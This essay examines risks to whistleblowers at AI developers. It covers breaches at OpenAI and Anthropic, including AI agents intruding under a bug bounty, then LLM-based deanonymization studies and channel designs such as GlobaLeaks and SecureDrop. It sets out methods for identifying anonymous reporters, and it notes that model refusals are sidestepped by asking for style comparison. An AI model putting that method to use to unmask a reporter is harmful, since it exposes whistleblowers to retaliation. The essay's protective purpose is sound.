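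For a reporter, the chat accounts may matter more than the code. An engineer who isn't sure whether a skipped test counts as a violation might ask a chatbot, or ask it to make a draft report clearer. The account would then hold a copy of the report under the engineer's own name before any reporting channel received it. This is a guess, but the habit seems likely at a company that makes a chatbot.

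#### Cathedral's intrusion into Anthropic

The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic came closer to the records that whistleblowers should worry about. Cathedral, a security startup founded by former members of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems. It did so under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to find and report security flaws. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) relays the Washington Post's report that Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages.

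Cathedral claimed that the breach took less than 12 hours. Anthropic said that Cathedral had first spent days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software, then switched to outside business software that Anthropic used for sales and administration. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* points out that the 12 hours therefore cover only the successful part of the search. Nobody has publicly named the vendors whose software was at fault.

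*前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (凤凰网, 2026) retells the Post's story in Chinese and gives the fullest account of the disagreement between the two companies. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems. It said these held some business contacts and basic user account records, and that Cathedral did not reach customers' conversations with Claude, the AI systems' code or the model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. It found no evidence that anyone else had used the flaws.

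Cathedral presented its findings as a warning to American companies that weaknesses in ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications. It also accused the startup of breaking some of the programme's rules and not fully disclosing what it had done inside Anthropic's systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to an absolute minimum.

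Both companies had reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government agencies and businesses, so a dramatic result is good advertising, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public. The most useful outside opinion comes from Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's invitation. He said the researchers had found significant problems. He thought the risk from connecting outside applications to company systems was hard to manage and shared by many companies, but that Anthropic could have managed it better.

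Even the undisputed facts are worrying for reporters, because an outsider got into HR systems, which at many companies would hold a complaint about retaliation. Cathedral also says it saw Slack messages, where case handlers might discuss a report. Meeting transcripts are another place where case information can be stored, and a whistleblowing policy is unlikely to mention them. If software automatically transcribes a meeting about a case, the text may include the reporter's name and participants' guesses about who else was involved. None of these accounts mentions whistleblowing records, so there is no reason to think that Cathedral read any.

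If Anthropic's complaint about incomplete disclosure is correct, the company can't rely on the intruder to say which files it opened and has to reconstruct this from its own logs. A reporter who wants to know whether someone read their case would then depend on the quality of those logs. Anthropic said only that its monitoring had flagged "some" of the activity before Cathedral came forward, which a real thief would not have done.

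#### Reuters on OpenAI's internal security

An employee with a valid login may be able to cause a breach without hacking anything. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story from November, draws on five people familiar with OpenAI's practices. They said staff had been raising security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to think management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

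One of their complaints was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to the code could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. It also kept much of its research documentation in Slack and on GitHub, a site for storing code. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material.

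OpenAI disputed part of this account, saying that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls and that its main repository does not contain the model weights. One of Reuters' sources agreed that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Two people told Reuters that a senior executive, Thibault Sottiaux, had recently taken charge of securing internal systems, and one of them said he had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers onto security infrastructure in August. So the sources' description of broad access may be partly out of date.

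The same story includes an example of how an insider might use an AI search tool. In October 2026, US federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he also used an AI tool meant for OpenAI employees to find internal documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and which officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

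If the allegation is true, the engineer used a tool provided by the company to piece together other people's movements. A manager trying to identify a whistleblower could search similarly for who had recently discussed a particular test or requested its results. Whether this works depends mostly on what the tool can read. Even a tool that searches only documents the user can already open saves a lot of effort, and one with broader permissions could reveal material the user should not see.

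However, tighter security also makes reporters easier to identify. Like OpenAI's "tenting", it narrows the group of people who could have reported a problem, and the new controls will probably also create more detailed access logs. OpenAI still has good reasons to tighten access, but it should treat those logs as records that can be used to identify reporters, and should limit who may search them.

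### How much these cases reveal about AI developers' channels

None of these intruders is known to have reached an AI developer's reporting channel. The risk to those channels is inferred from related cases, and the inference is stronger for some copies of a report than for others.

Copies of whistleblower reports in ordinary company systems look the most exposed. Outsiders reached internal messages or employee accounts at OpenAI in 2023 and 2026, and HR systems at Anthropic in 2026. It is unclear how much material about reports those systems contain, because the companies' policies mostly don't specify this. The 2026 intruders were researchers who reported what they found. They showed that outsiders could get in, but they didn't harm any whistleblower.

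The inference is weaker for the hotline vendors' databases, because P3 is a single company with different clients, and a vendor that serves large corporations may have much better security. But a theft from a vendor would probably do more damage, because it could expose the most complete copies of reports from many employers at once. The Italian cases also show that buying a specialised product doesn't guarantee even basic encryption.

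Even if the news has never reported a breach of an AI developer's whistleblowing channel, one may have happened. The public learned of the theft from OpenAI's forum more than a year after it happened, and only because two people talked to the New York Times. A company that found an intruder in its case files might be legally required to tell someone, but the affected whistleblowers could still be the last to find out.

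In the table, "at risk" means that the data was open to exposure without any reported leak.

| Case | Fault | Data exposed or at risk | Missing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3, stored tips | Readable passwords and apparently unencrypted messages, with records going back decades | Tips, chat logs and tipsters' personal details | Encryption of stored data, and deletion of old tips |
| P3, tracking option | Clients could turn on the recording of network addresses | At risk: addresses from the previous 90 days | A system unable to record addresses, or a clear warning to tipsters |
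| Sapienza University | No adequate limit on who could open reporters' details | The identities of two reporters | Access for authorised staff only |
| Bologna Airport | No HTTPS and no encrypted storage | At risk: identities, reports and attachments | Encryption in transit and in storage |
| Perugia hospital | Firewall logs of visits to the reporting application, and a badly handled login | At risk: the identities of people who visited the application | No logging of visits, and new login details at each handover |
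| Isweb, Perugia's supplier | No proper contract terms with its hosting provider | At risk: data stored for its customers | Binding terms for every subcontractor |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Not public | Employees' forum discussions | Not known |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Two critical vulnerabilities used together | Several employees' ChatGPT accounts and internal code | Not known beyond fixing the flaws |
| Anthropic, October 2026 | Flaws in outside business software | Meeting transcripts, pay details and Slack messages, by Cathedral's account | Tighter limits on what connected software can reach |
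| OpenAI, alleged insider search | An AI tool that could find documents unrelated to the user's job | Documents about executives' travel and meetings | Search permissions based on need, and review of unusual searches |

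## Testing whether AI analysis can identify a reporter

OpenAI may already use AI to look for leakers. In February 2026, Palazzolo, a journalist at The Information, reported that when a news article about the company's internal affairs appears, its security staff give the text to a special version of ChatGPT that can read employees' Slack messages, emails and documents. The tool finds the files and channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them, according to *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, The Decoder's summary of that story.

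The story rests on one unnamed source, and there is no public evidence that the tool has ever identified anyone. The story is technically plausible because OpenAI's engineers had recently presented an internal AI agent that lets employees use plain language to analyze Slack messages, Google Docs and other company records. That agent could be the special version, but this is a guess.

A tool used to search for people who talk to the press could also be used to search for someone who reported through an internal channel, since it could take an anonymous hotline report as easily as a news article. The report would probably contain more identifying details, because an engineer includes them so that an investigator can check the complaint, whereas journalists often leave them out to protect a source. Unless the company has rules about who may search staff messages, a manager who obtains the report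 could paste it into the tool.

### Narrowing the list without finding a name

Suppose the engineer who anonymously reported the skipped cyberattack test works at a company with 3,000 staff. OpenAI was about that size when former employees told Palazzolo, as reported in *The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*, that everyone there constantly used Slack to discuss their work.

The manager can start by checking who has access to the information in the report. The reporter wrote that the results folder is empty and that the release tracker shows the test as done. Perhaps 40 people can open the folder and 200 can see the tracker, but only 12 can see both. Fewer people usually have access to all the facts in a report than to any one of them, so details that seem harmless on their own can identify the reporter when combined.

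The folder's permissions don't show who heard about it from a colleague, so the manager can also search for people who discussed the test. The same search will find staff who have complained about skipped tests in general. A general complaint is weak evidence that someone made this report, but a manager who already finds those people annoying may give it too much weight.

Timing can rule people out. If the report arrived on Tuesday evening, someone who first opened the folder on Wednesday probably didn't write it. If the manager edited the tracker on Tuesday afternoon and the report describes the old entry, the author probably last looked at the tracker before the edit. Logs of visits to the reporting site, like those the Perugia hospital's firewall kept, would also help identify the author.

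Finally, the manager can compare the report with months of messages from each remaining suspect. One method is stylometry, which identifies authors by measurable features of their writing, such as sentence length, punctuation and the frequency of common words. A language model can also compare the texts directly and pick out details such as an odd phrase shared by the report and one person's messages.

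A patient investigator could have done all this by hand. AI mainly lowers the cost. Few employers would have paid someone to read 3,000 people's messages over one complaint.

### Matching people across accounts

Most of the evidence on how well language models do this comes from online accounts, not workplaces. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built a system that takes a pseudonymous person's posts and looks for the same person in a large set of other profiles. It works in four stages:

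1. **Extract.** A language model turns the posts into a short profile covering things like work, interests and location.
2. **Search.** Software converts each profile into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the candidates with the most similar numbers.
3. **Reason.** A stronger model reads the closest candidates, up to 100 of them, and picks one or none.
4. **Calibrate.** Each match gets a confidence score, so that the attacker can discard the doubtful ones.

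The two measures of success are precision, the share of the attacker's guesses that are right, and recall, the share of findable people whom the attacker correctly identifies. An attacker who wants higher precision has to make fewer guesses, which lowers recall.

Testing such a system requires knowing the right answers. Lermen and colleagues therefore used people who had publicly linked their own accounts, and removed the links and names before the test. They also split individual users' histories in two and checked whether the system could match the halves.

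| What the system had to match | People to find | Candidates | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles with accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum | 987 | About 89,000 | 45.1% |
| Reddit users' posts in a general film forum with their posts in specialist ones | 9,781 | 9,781 | 2.8% |
| Reddit users' older comments with their newer ones, after a one-year gap | 5,000 | 10,000 | About a third |

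At 90% precision, recall rose to about 55% in the LinkedIn test and 8.5% in the film test. Researchers had earlier used a statistical method to match anonymous Netflix ratings with public film reviews. An adapted version of that method found only 0.1% of people in the LinkedIn test.

The film result was low because the system had only opinions about films to work with, and most users had mentioned only one or two of the same films in both places. Recall at 90% precision was 3.1% for users with one film in common and 48.1% for those with ten or more.

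The researchers also tried a simpler method. They gave an AI agent a description of an unknown person and let it search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of 338 Hacker News users, at $1 to $4 per user, and 90% of the names it gave were right. It then tried to identify 33 scientists from interviews that Anthropic had published with some identifying details removed. It named 11, and the researchers judged 9 of those names correct, though they couldn't fully verify this.

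### Whether the results carry over to a workplace

Identifying the author would be easier in some ways for an employer than for someone searching the internet. The employer has a complete list of candidates, with years of messages under their real names. It can also be fairly sure that the author is on the list, whereas data from the internet may not include the author at all.

Working at a large company wouldn't protect a reporter much. In the LinkedIn test, increasing the number of candidates from 1,000 to 89,000 only lowered recall at 90% precision from 68% to 55%.

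But the system worked mainly from what people had revealed about their lives, often over hundreds of comments. A one-page report about a skipped test won't mention where the engineer went to school. The suspects also share an employer, a project and much of their vocabulary, so details that distinguish one person from 89,000 strangers may not distinguish them from their colleagues.

The people in the tests weren't hiding, either. Lermen and colleagues accept that people who link their accounts publicly are probably easier to find than average, so the recall figures may be too high. They also cite other researchers' work in which the best language models did well on Wikipedia text but struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions. A careful whistleblower's report may resemble an anonymised court decision more than a Reddit history.

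A test on a news archive is closer to the manager's last step, comparing a text with writing samples from a few suspects. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the articles along with features they had computed, such as average word length, sentence length and punctuation counts. They scored the results by F1, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect.

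With one suspect, the score rose from 0.67 when the system had 10 of the person's earlier articles to 0.83 when it had 500. Most of the gain came from the first 300 or so. A regular Slack user might write 300 messages in a few weeks, though they would be much shorter than articles. Even with hundreds of articles from each suspect, the score fell to 0.60 for three suspects and 0.36 for ten, so style was a poor guide to which of ten people wrote an article.

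That is somewhat reassuring for the engineer, who is one of twelve. But news articles may be unusually hard to tell apart because they tend to follow similar conventions. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025, and newer models may do better.

### Naming an author from a single text

Later models can sometimes name an author without web search or samples of the author's other writing. In the preprint *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (1 December 2026), Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models one text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access and no list of suspects.

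The most relevant test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public, so no model could have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews.

An employer would also have a staff list. When the researchers gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers and told it to choose from those names, it identified the correct reviewer for 76% of a sample of 2,000 reviews. It could have scored at most 84%, because some reviewers had opted out of the list.

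This should worry people at AI developers more than people at most other companies. A peer review, like the engineer's report, is a technical criticism by someone who expects to stay anonymous. Many AI researchers also write for conferences like ICML.

A model is much better at identifying people when it has probably seen more of their writing in training. Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 to rate how familiar it was with each reviewer's name. It correctly attributed 76% of reviews by the people it rated most familiar and none by the people it rated unfamiliar. On Reddit, it named the author of 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in that forum over the past year, but only 2% of comments by users who had been inactive there.

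This method therefore leaves a safety researcher with a popular blog badly exposed, but it may not identify an engineer who has published nothing. Deleting the blog now wouldn't help, because existing models were already trained on it. An employer could try to identify someone who has published little by giving the model each suspect's Slack messages, but the study didn't test this.

Content can identify a writer, as can style. In a test on 34 recent research papers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw only a few keywords for each paper and named two researchers who worked on the topic. One of the two was an author of the paper 12% of the time. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%. When the model read the full text and named an author, it was right for 76% of papers. Fable 5.2 identified 80% of the public reviewers who cited their own work, but only 17% of those who didn't. A whistleblower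 who links to a design document they wrote takes much the same risk.

Safeguards in the models would rarely prevent attempts to identify a reporter. The Claude models refused most often, but they declined fewer than 2% of the researchers' requests through the programming interface. Zhang and Zhang found that models usually rejected a direct request to deanonymise an author but would often compare the text's style with that of known authors. An AI developer can also run its own models and presumably switch off such refusals.

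### A worked example

Suppose access records narrow the 3,000 staff to 12 people, each equally likely (about 8%) to have written the report. The manager then compares writing styles and finds features in the report that are ten times as likely to appear if the engineer wrote it as if any one of the other eleven did.

Updating the probabilities means giving the engineer a weight of 10 and each of the 11 others a weight of 1. The weights add up to 21, so the probability that the engineer wrote the report is now 10/21, or 48%. If the engineer were a hundred times as likely as each of the others to write a report with these features, the probability would be 100/111, or 90%.

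The result depended mostly on the access records, which had narrowed the list of possible reporters. If the manager had started with all 3,000 staff, evidence favoring the engineer ten to one over each other employee would have raised the probability that the engineer was the reporter to only 10/3,009, or 0.3%. Evidence favoring the engineer a hundred to one would have raised it to only about 3%.

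With the top suspect at 48%, it is still slightly more likely than not that one of the other eleven wrote the report, though the result may feel conclusive because each of them is now below 5%. A manager who punished the top suspect on this evidence would get the wrong person about half the time.

I know of no way to estimate from these studies what ratio a real comparison would produce. In the ICML test with the list of names, Fable 5.2 in effect found evidence more than 10,000 times as likely if the right reviewer wrote the review as if a typical other reviewer did, since it takes roughly that much to get from 1 in 3,672 to 76%. But part of that evidence must have been about the reviewer's field, and the engineer works in the same field as the whole team. The ratio would probably be far lower among twelve close colleagues.

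### How the wrong person can be blamed

One mistake is to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the manager finds that the engineer discussed cyberattack tests more than anyone else, and judges this ten times more likely if the engineer wrote the report than if someone else did. A model then rates the engineer's writing as similar to the report, which seems to add another factor of ten. Applying both factors raises the probability that the engineer is the author to 90%. But if the writing seems similar mostly because both texts are about cyberattack tests, the second finding largely repeats the first, and the probability is closer to 48%.

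A comparison can also produce a match by chance. If it flags 5% of innocent people as strong matches, it has a 43% chance of flagging at least one of eleven innocent colleagues (1 − 0.95¹¹). It would flag about 150 innocent people across the whole company.

The list itself may be wrong. If the real author heard about the empty folder over lunch and never opened it, all twelve suspects are innocent, but one of them will still come out on top. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how much this matters:

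Precision = π*T* / (π*T* + π*M* + (1 − π)*F*)

Here π is the probability that the author is on the list. When the author is on it, the tool names the right person with probability *T* and a wrong one with probability *M*. When the author isn't on it, the tool still names somebody with probability *F*. Suppose *T* is 60%, *M* is 10% and *F* is 30%. If the author is certain to be on the list, 86% of the names the tool gives are right. If π is 50%, the figure falls to 60%, even though *T*, *M* and *F* haven't changed.

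Some models are also overconfident. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly named only 5% of the ICML reviewers but reported the highest average confidence of the five models. Fable 5.2 was far better calibrated. When it reported at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time, and it rarely gave a wrong name with high confidence. However, these figures come from tests on public texts, many of them by people with a large online presence, and may not hold for engineers who are absent from the model's training data.

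Running the comparison several times would show that some of the names are guesses, which a manager who runs the tool once wouldn't see. Fable 5.2 gave the same name in all five runs for only a third of Reddit comments, and most of the changes were from one wrong name to another.

Somebody could frame a colleague by imitating their writing style. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of Reddit users, giving it only the username and the forum. For 45% of the 166 users whom it knew well and had identified from real comments, it attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user being imitated. A more ordinary risk is that the reporter copies a phrase from a colleague's message, perhaps to describe the problem accurately, and the manager mistakes the colleague for the reporter.

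### Testing the defences

#### Removing names

Removing names from a report is necessary but does little against these methods. The LinkedIn test shows this, since the researchers had already removed names, links and other direct identifiers from the Hacker News accounts.

Xin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 using medical records and chatbot conversations. According to Lermen and colleagues' summary, commercial software for removing personal information left enough information in the text for someone with outside knowledge to infer sensitive facts about the people in it. An employer has a lot of such knowledge about its own staff.

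*Silencing the Risk, Not the Whistle* (Staufer, Pallas and Berendt, 2024) describes a tool meant to make whistleblowers harder to identify from their writing. The software marks words that might identify the writer and asks the writer to help judge the risk. It then removes or generalises the risky words, and a language model rewrites the result in a neutral style. On film reviews by 62 authors, this cut the accuracy of an authorship classifier from 98.8% to 31.2%, while keeping up to 73% of the original meaning.

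That was a large improvement, but 31% is still about 19 times the rate expected from random guessing. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the test predates models that can name an author from one text. Asking the writer still seems right, since software can't detect that only five people opened a certain folder.

#### Rewriting the report with a model

Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to hide the author's style while keeping the content, then asked Argon and Opus 5.5 to identify the authors again. For a set of private peer reviews, accuracy fell from about 41% to 15%. For research papers, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because a paper's content points to its authors whatever the wording. Rewriting also gave little protection to story writers whom the model knew very well. Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 32 out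 of 34 of these stories before rewriting, and of 27.5 on average afterwards.

Zhang and Zhang found that simply telling a model to paraphrase lowered the score for a search aimed at one suspect from 0.83 to 0.76. When they told the model which features had identified the author and asked it to change those, the score fell to 0.56, close to chance. A reporter could try this by asking a model what is distinctive about a draft, but couldn't check the result against the employer's evidence.

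The rewritten report would probably look like AI writing, which current models detect well. This shouldn't matter at a company where many people write with AI.

#### Leaving things out

Rewriting a report can't hide what the reporter knows. If only 12 people could know both facts in the report, then even after a perfect rewrite, someone guessing at random among them has a 1 in 12 chance of naming the engineer who wrote it. Lowering that chance requires leaving out one of the facts, so that more people could have written the report.

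Suppose the engineer says only that the lab did not run a promised cyberattack test before the release, and suppose 60 people could have known this. The figures below are illustrative.

| Report | Possible authors | How much likelier the style is under the engineer | Probability that the engineer wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail, very distinctive style | 12 | 100 times | 90% |
| Full detail, somewhat distinctive style | 12 | 10 times | 48% |
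| Full detail, rewritten | 12 | 2 times | 15% |
| Less detail, not rewritten | 60 | 10 times | 14% |
| Less detail, rewritten | 60 | 2 times | 3% |

In this example, leaving out a detail protects the engineer about as well as rewriting does, and the two work best together. But a vaguer report is easier to dismiss. As a possible compromise, the engineer could ask the investigator to check the results of every test promised for that release. This would lead the investigator to the empty folder without revealing that the engineer had opened it. It won't work if the investigator is lazy, or if only one test was due.

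### Asking a chatbot for help

If the engineer asks an online chatbot to rewrite the report, the resulting record could be much more revealing than any stylistic clue, because a draft saved under the engineer's own account would let the manager identify them without having to estimate who wrote it.

Halgand-Mishra (2026), in *Whistleblowers, Stop Talking to Generative AI Chatbots*, advises whistleblowers against using them at all. She runs The Signals Network, a whistleblower support organisation. Several people had recently come to it on ChatGPT's recommendation, and she worried about how much they had already told ChatGPT. When one of her colleagues posed as a whistleblower, ChatGPT warned that the company might store and review the conversation, and that it "should not be treated as a secure whistleblowing channel".

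The records can reach other people in several ways. Halgand-Mishra cites a Stanford study of six large US companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which found that all six train their models on chats by default. She also notes that a US federal court ordered OpenAI to produce users' logs in a copyright case. Dave Jochnowitz, an employment lawyer she quotes, thinks companies in disputes with whistleblowers could start asking for such logs. Attorney-client privilege might not cover them, even if the whistleblower had shared the conversation with a lawyer.

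This is a lawyer's prediction rather than a ruling in a whistleblower's case, and courts may be more protective. But the engineer has to decide what to type without knowing how a court would rule.

People who work for AI developers have an extra problem, because their employer may run the chatbot. If they use a work account, the company may be able to read the conversation as easily as it reads Slack. A personal account should be harder for a manager to read, but the chats may still be stored on the employer's servers. Hacktron's intrusion in July 2026 also showed that an outsider could take over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts.

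Using a competitor's chatbot keeps the conversation from the employer unless a court orders its disclosure. But pasting internal test results into it could break the engineer's confidentiality agreement and give the employer another reason to fire them. A model that runs entirely on a personal computer avoids both problems, although the draft may remain on the disk.

Halgand-Mishra recommends talking to an expert lawyer and using an app such as Signal for messages. Signal has end-to-end encryption, so only the sender and the recipient hold the keys, and the company that runs the service can't read their messages. Encryption doesn't protect messages on a phone that its owner agrees to unlock. According to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), OpenAI's security team was looking for the source of a news article about a new model in September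 2026 when it asked three researchers, whom the company later dismissed, to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their Signal chats.

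## Designing the channel so that stolen data reveals little

The engineer can leave details out of a report, but whoever builds the channel decides what the system stores alongside it. Two free systems, GlobaLeaks and SecureDrop, are good models because their developers publish how the systems work. GlobaLeaks is reporting software for employers, newsrooms and activists. SecureDrop, which the nonprofit Freedom of the Press Foundation develops, lets sources send documents to journalists. An AI developer is unlikely to use SecureDrop as its hotline, but SecureDrop's *Threat Model* lists what an intruder would get from each machine, and a company could ask any hotline vendor for a similar list.

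Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has also become more specific since it fined Bologna Airport and the Perugia hospital. In October 2025 it issued an opinion on draft national guidelines for internal channels, *Parere sugli schemi di “Linee guida in materia di whistleblowing”* (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025).

### Collecting no identity or network address

The form should make the whistleblower's name optional, and the server should not record the network address a report came from, because thieves can't steal information that the channel never stored.

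GlobaLeaks' *Application security* describes two ways to protect a reporter's IP address. The software avoids logging data that could identify a reporter. It also accepts visitors through Tor, a network that relays traffic through several volunteers' computers so that the website never receives the visitor's own address. Tor is the stronger protection, because an operator whose server receives addresses without saving them could start saving them later, as P3's clients could by changing a setting.

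GlobaLeaks' *Threat model* reserves the word "anonymous" for reporters who use Tor and haven't given their name. It classes people who use an ordinary browser as "confidential", since other parties might log their IP address. An employee whose company promises anonymity could ask which of the two it means.

Attachments can undo these protections. A file may carry hidden data, such as its author's account name, and GlobaLeaks leaves that data in by default because it may be evidence. It suggests that recipients share documents with outsiders as paper printouts. If the engineer attaches a screenshot of the empty results folder, the image itself may show a username.

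Without reporters' IP addresses, a company has less control over abuse. GlobaLeaks makes each visitor's browser solve a small calculation, which slows down a program sending thousands of reports but isn't noticeable to someone sending one. By default it also accepts only ten reports an hour for each organisation. Someone who knew this could send ten junk reports an hour and shut everyone else out, so administrators need to watch the limit and raise it if necessary.

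The company also gives up the ability to trace threats of violence, which was the reason for P3's tracking option. That loss is serious for a school but probably small for an AI developer's safety hotline.

### Keeping visits out of the company's logs

Even if the reporting site records nothing, the employer's own equipment may show who visited it, as happened at the Perugia hospital. When staff report from the employer's network, the guidelines that the Garante reviewed require the employer to make sure nobody can trace them through the reporting platform or equipment such as firewalls.

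WhistleblowingIT, a free GlobaLeaks hosting service that more than 1,700 Italian organisations use, gives similar advice in *Adempimenti in termini di trattamento dei dati personali* (WhistleblowingIT, 2024). It considers the problem especially important where staff can open the form only from office computers. An employer can instead put the form on the public internet, so that staff can use their own devices at home. The employer should also configure its firewall, web filters and anything else that records web visits, including security software on laptops, not to log visits to the site.

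Someone watching live network traffic can still identify a reporter by their visits to the channel. GlobaLeaks accepts that an observer who can't decrypt the traffic may still tell reporters from recipients by their different patterns. Tor hides which site a person visits, but using Tor may itself stand out in an office.

A visit to the reporting site would reveal less if many other people visited it too. In the earlier example, where 1% of staff visited each week, there was a 96% chance that the engineer was the only visitor among the five people who had opened the empty folder. If the intranet's front page connected to the reporting site whenever somebody opened it, and 60% of staff opened it each week, that chance would fall to about 3% (0.4⁴). A careful observer might still notice that one visit lasted longer than the rest.

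Switching off logs also makes attacks on the site harder to notice. WhistleblowingIT's *Documentazione a supporto del titolare per la valutazione di impatto* (2024) describes a reasonable compromise, in which the service logs what recipients and administrators do but omits the network address and browser type from its entries about reporters. A case handler who opens files out of curiosity would therefore appear in the logs.

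### Encrypting each report to named recipients

Bologna Airport's system stored reports in a form that anyone who got into the database could read. GlobaLeaks locks each report so that its recipients can open it and other users can't. GlobaLeaks' *Encryption protocol* gives the steps:

1. When a recipient first logs in, the server creates two linked keys for them: a public key, which locks data, and a private key, which unlocks it. The server stores the private key in a form that only the recipient's password can open.
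2. When the engineer submits the report, the server creates another pair of keys for that report alone. It uses the public one to lock the text, the attachments and any later comments.
3. The server makes a copy of the report's private key for each recipient, and locks each copy with that recipient's public key.
4. When a recipient logs in, the password unlocks their private key, which unlocks the report's key, which unlocks the report.

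A thief who copies the whole database can't read the reports, because both the reports and the keys that decrypt them are encrypted. The whistleblower's manager can't read the report either, even with an account on the system, unless someone has added the manager as a recipient.

A forgotten password can make reports unreadable, so GlobaLeaks gives each recipient a recovery key. It also offers "key escrow", which lets an administrator unlock other people's accounts. The developers recommend escrow to protect against lost passwords, but advise against it where only recipients should have access. If escrow is on, an executive who can give orders to the administrator can probably get access to the reports.

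GlobaLeaks asks operators to document their decision on escrow in their privacy policies, so employees may be able to check it. Naming two or three recipients seems a safer way to avoid losing reports, though each extra recipient adds another password a thief could steal.

#### What a running server can see

Encryption on a server protects stored reports better than new ones. SecureDrop's server stores only encrypted reports on its disk, but it receives each report in readable form and may hold it in memory for up to 24 hours. An intruder who copies the disk and leaves gets no readable reports, but one who stays can read new reports as they arrive. GlobaLeaks has a similar weakness because its server creates the encryption keys and unlocks them while people are using the site.

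An independent audit found other limits in SecureDrop's basic design, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Security audit of new SecureDrop Inbox completed*. The system has no safeguard if someone steals the key that unlocks submissions, and it doesn't separate what different journalists can read. GlobaLeaks limits the damage better, since a thief with one recipient's key can open only the reports addressed to that recipient.

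End-to-end encryption would encrypt the report on the engineer's device, before it reaches the server. GlobaLeaks uses the same term for encryption between the browser and its server, which is a weaker protection. *The SecureDrop Protocol* (Berra, Linker and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that encrypts on the device, which Freedom of the Press Foundation planned to start building into SecureDrop in 2026. The design stores nothing on the source's side. It also removes the need for accounts and limits the metadata that the server can collect, according to the Foundation's *Introducing SecureDrop Protocol*.

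A browser normally downloads its encryption program from the same website that should not be able to read the report. A dishonest operator could send a whistleblower a version that keeps a copy of the report. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *SecureDrop looking back at 2025* describes WEBCAT, a project the Foundation is working on that would let browsers verify the code first. Until something like it is in use, a whistleblower who encrypts in a browser has to trust whoever runs the site.

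### Giving the reporter a mailbox with a random code

If the engineer leaves no name or address, the investigator can't write to them. GlobaLeaks therefore gives each reporter a random 16-digit receipt that lets them open the report and exchange messages with its recipients. The receipt looks like a phone number, which makes it easier to hide.

The receipt also unlocks the reporter's encryption key. P3 stored its passwords in readable form, but GlobaLeaks doesn't store the receipt, so someone who steals the database has to guess it. There are 10¹⁶ possible receipts, and GlobaLeaks aims to make each guess take about a second of computing. At that rate, a million computers would need about 160 years, on average, to find a particular receipt. Recipients' passwords are probably an easier target because people choose them, although GlobaLeaks rejects any shorter than 12 characters.

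A thief who finds the receipt written down doesn't have to guess it. SecureDrop's equivalent, a codename, exposes less if stolen. Someone who obtains it can pose as the source and read any replies the source hasn't deleted, but can't decrypt the documents the source sent.

Follow-up is slower than with a named reporter because the engineer sees the investigator's questions only at the next login. If the engineer loses the receipt, the conversation ends, because the company has nowhere to send a new one. GlobaLeaks suggests that companies promise follow-up only to people who give their names, and treat anonymous reports as tips that may get one. That would be a poor rule for the skipped test, because the release is only days away and the empty folder is easy to check.

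Handlers can also use the mailbox to extract the reporter's identity, as happened in P3's chats with tipsters. A reporter can reveal their name later but can't withdraw it once given, so handlers should explain why they need it before they ask.

### Keeping report text out of email and chat

The Garante considers email alone inadequate for receiving reports. Mail systems routinely log who sent a message and when, which could identify the reporter, especially if they use a work account. An employer that still wants to use email has to adopt specific countermeasures and justify them in its data protection impact assessment.

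Email can also expose a report after it arrives, so a notification should tell the handler only that a case is waiting. GlobaLeaks can encrypt notifications with PGP, but doesn't by default. Even an encrypted notification shows when the report came in, and a manager could compare that time with access logs to identify the reporter. The system could blur the timing by sending notifications once a day, except for reports marked urgent.

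Some tools keep leaks off the server but leave them exposed elsewhere. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's article *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers* describes MyPrivacyPolls Gray, a tool that a Harvard laboratory is developing. It stores nothing on a server and delivers each leak to a journalist's email inbox, where a thief who broke in might find them all.

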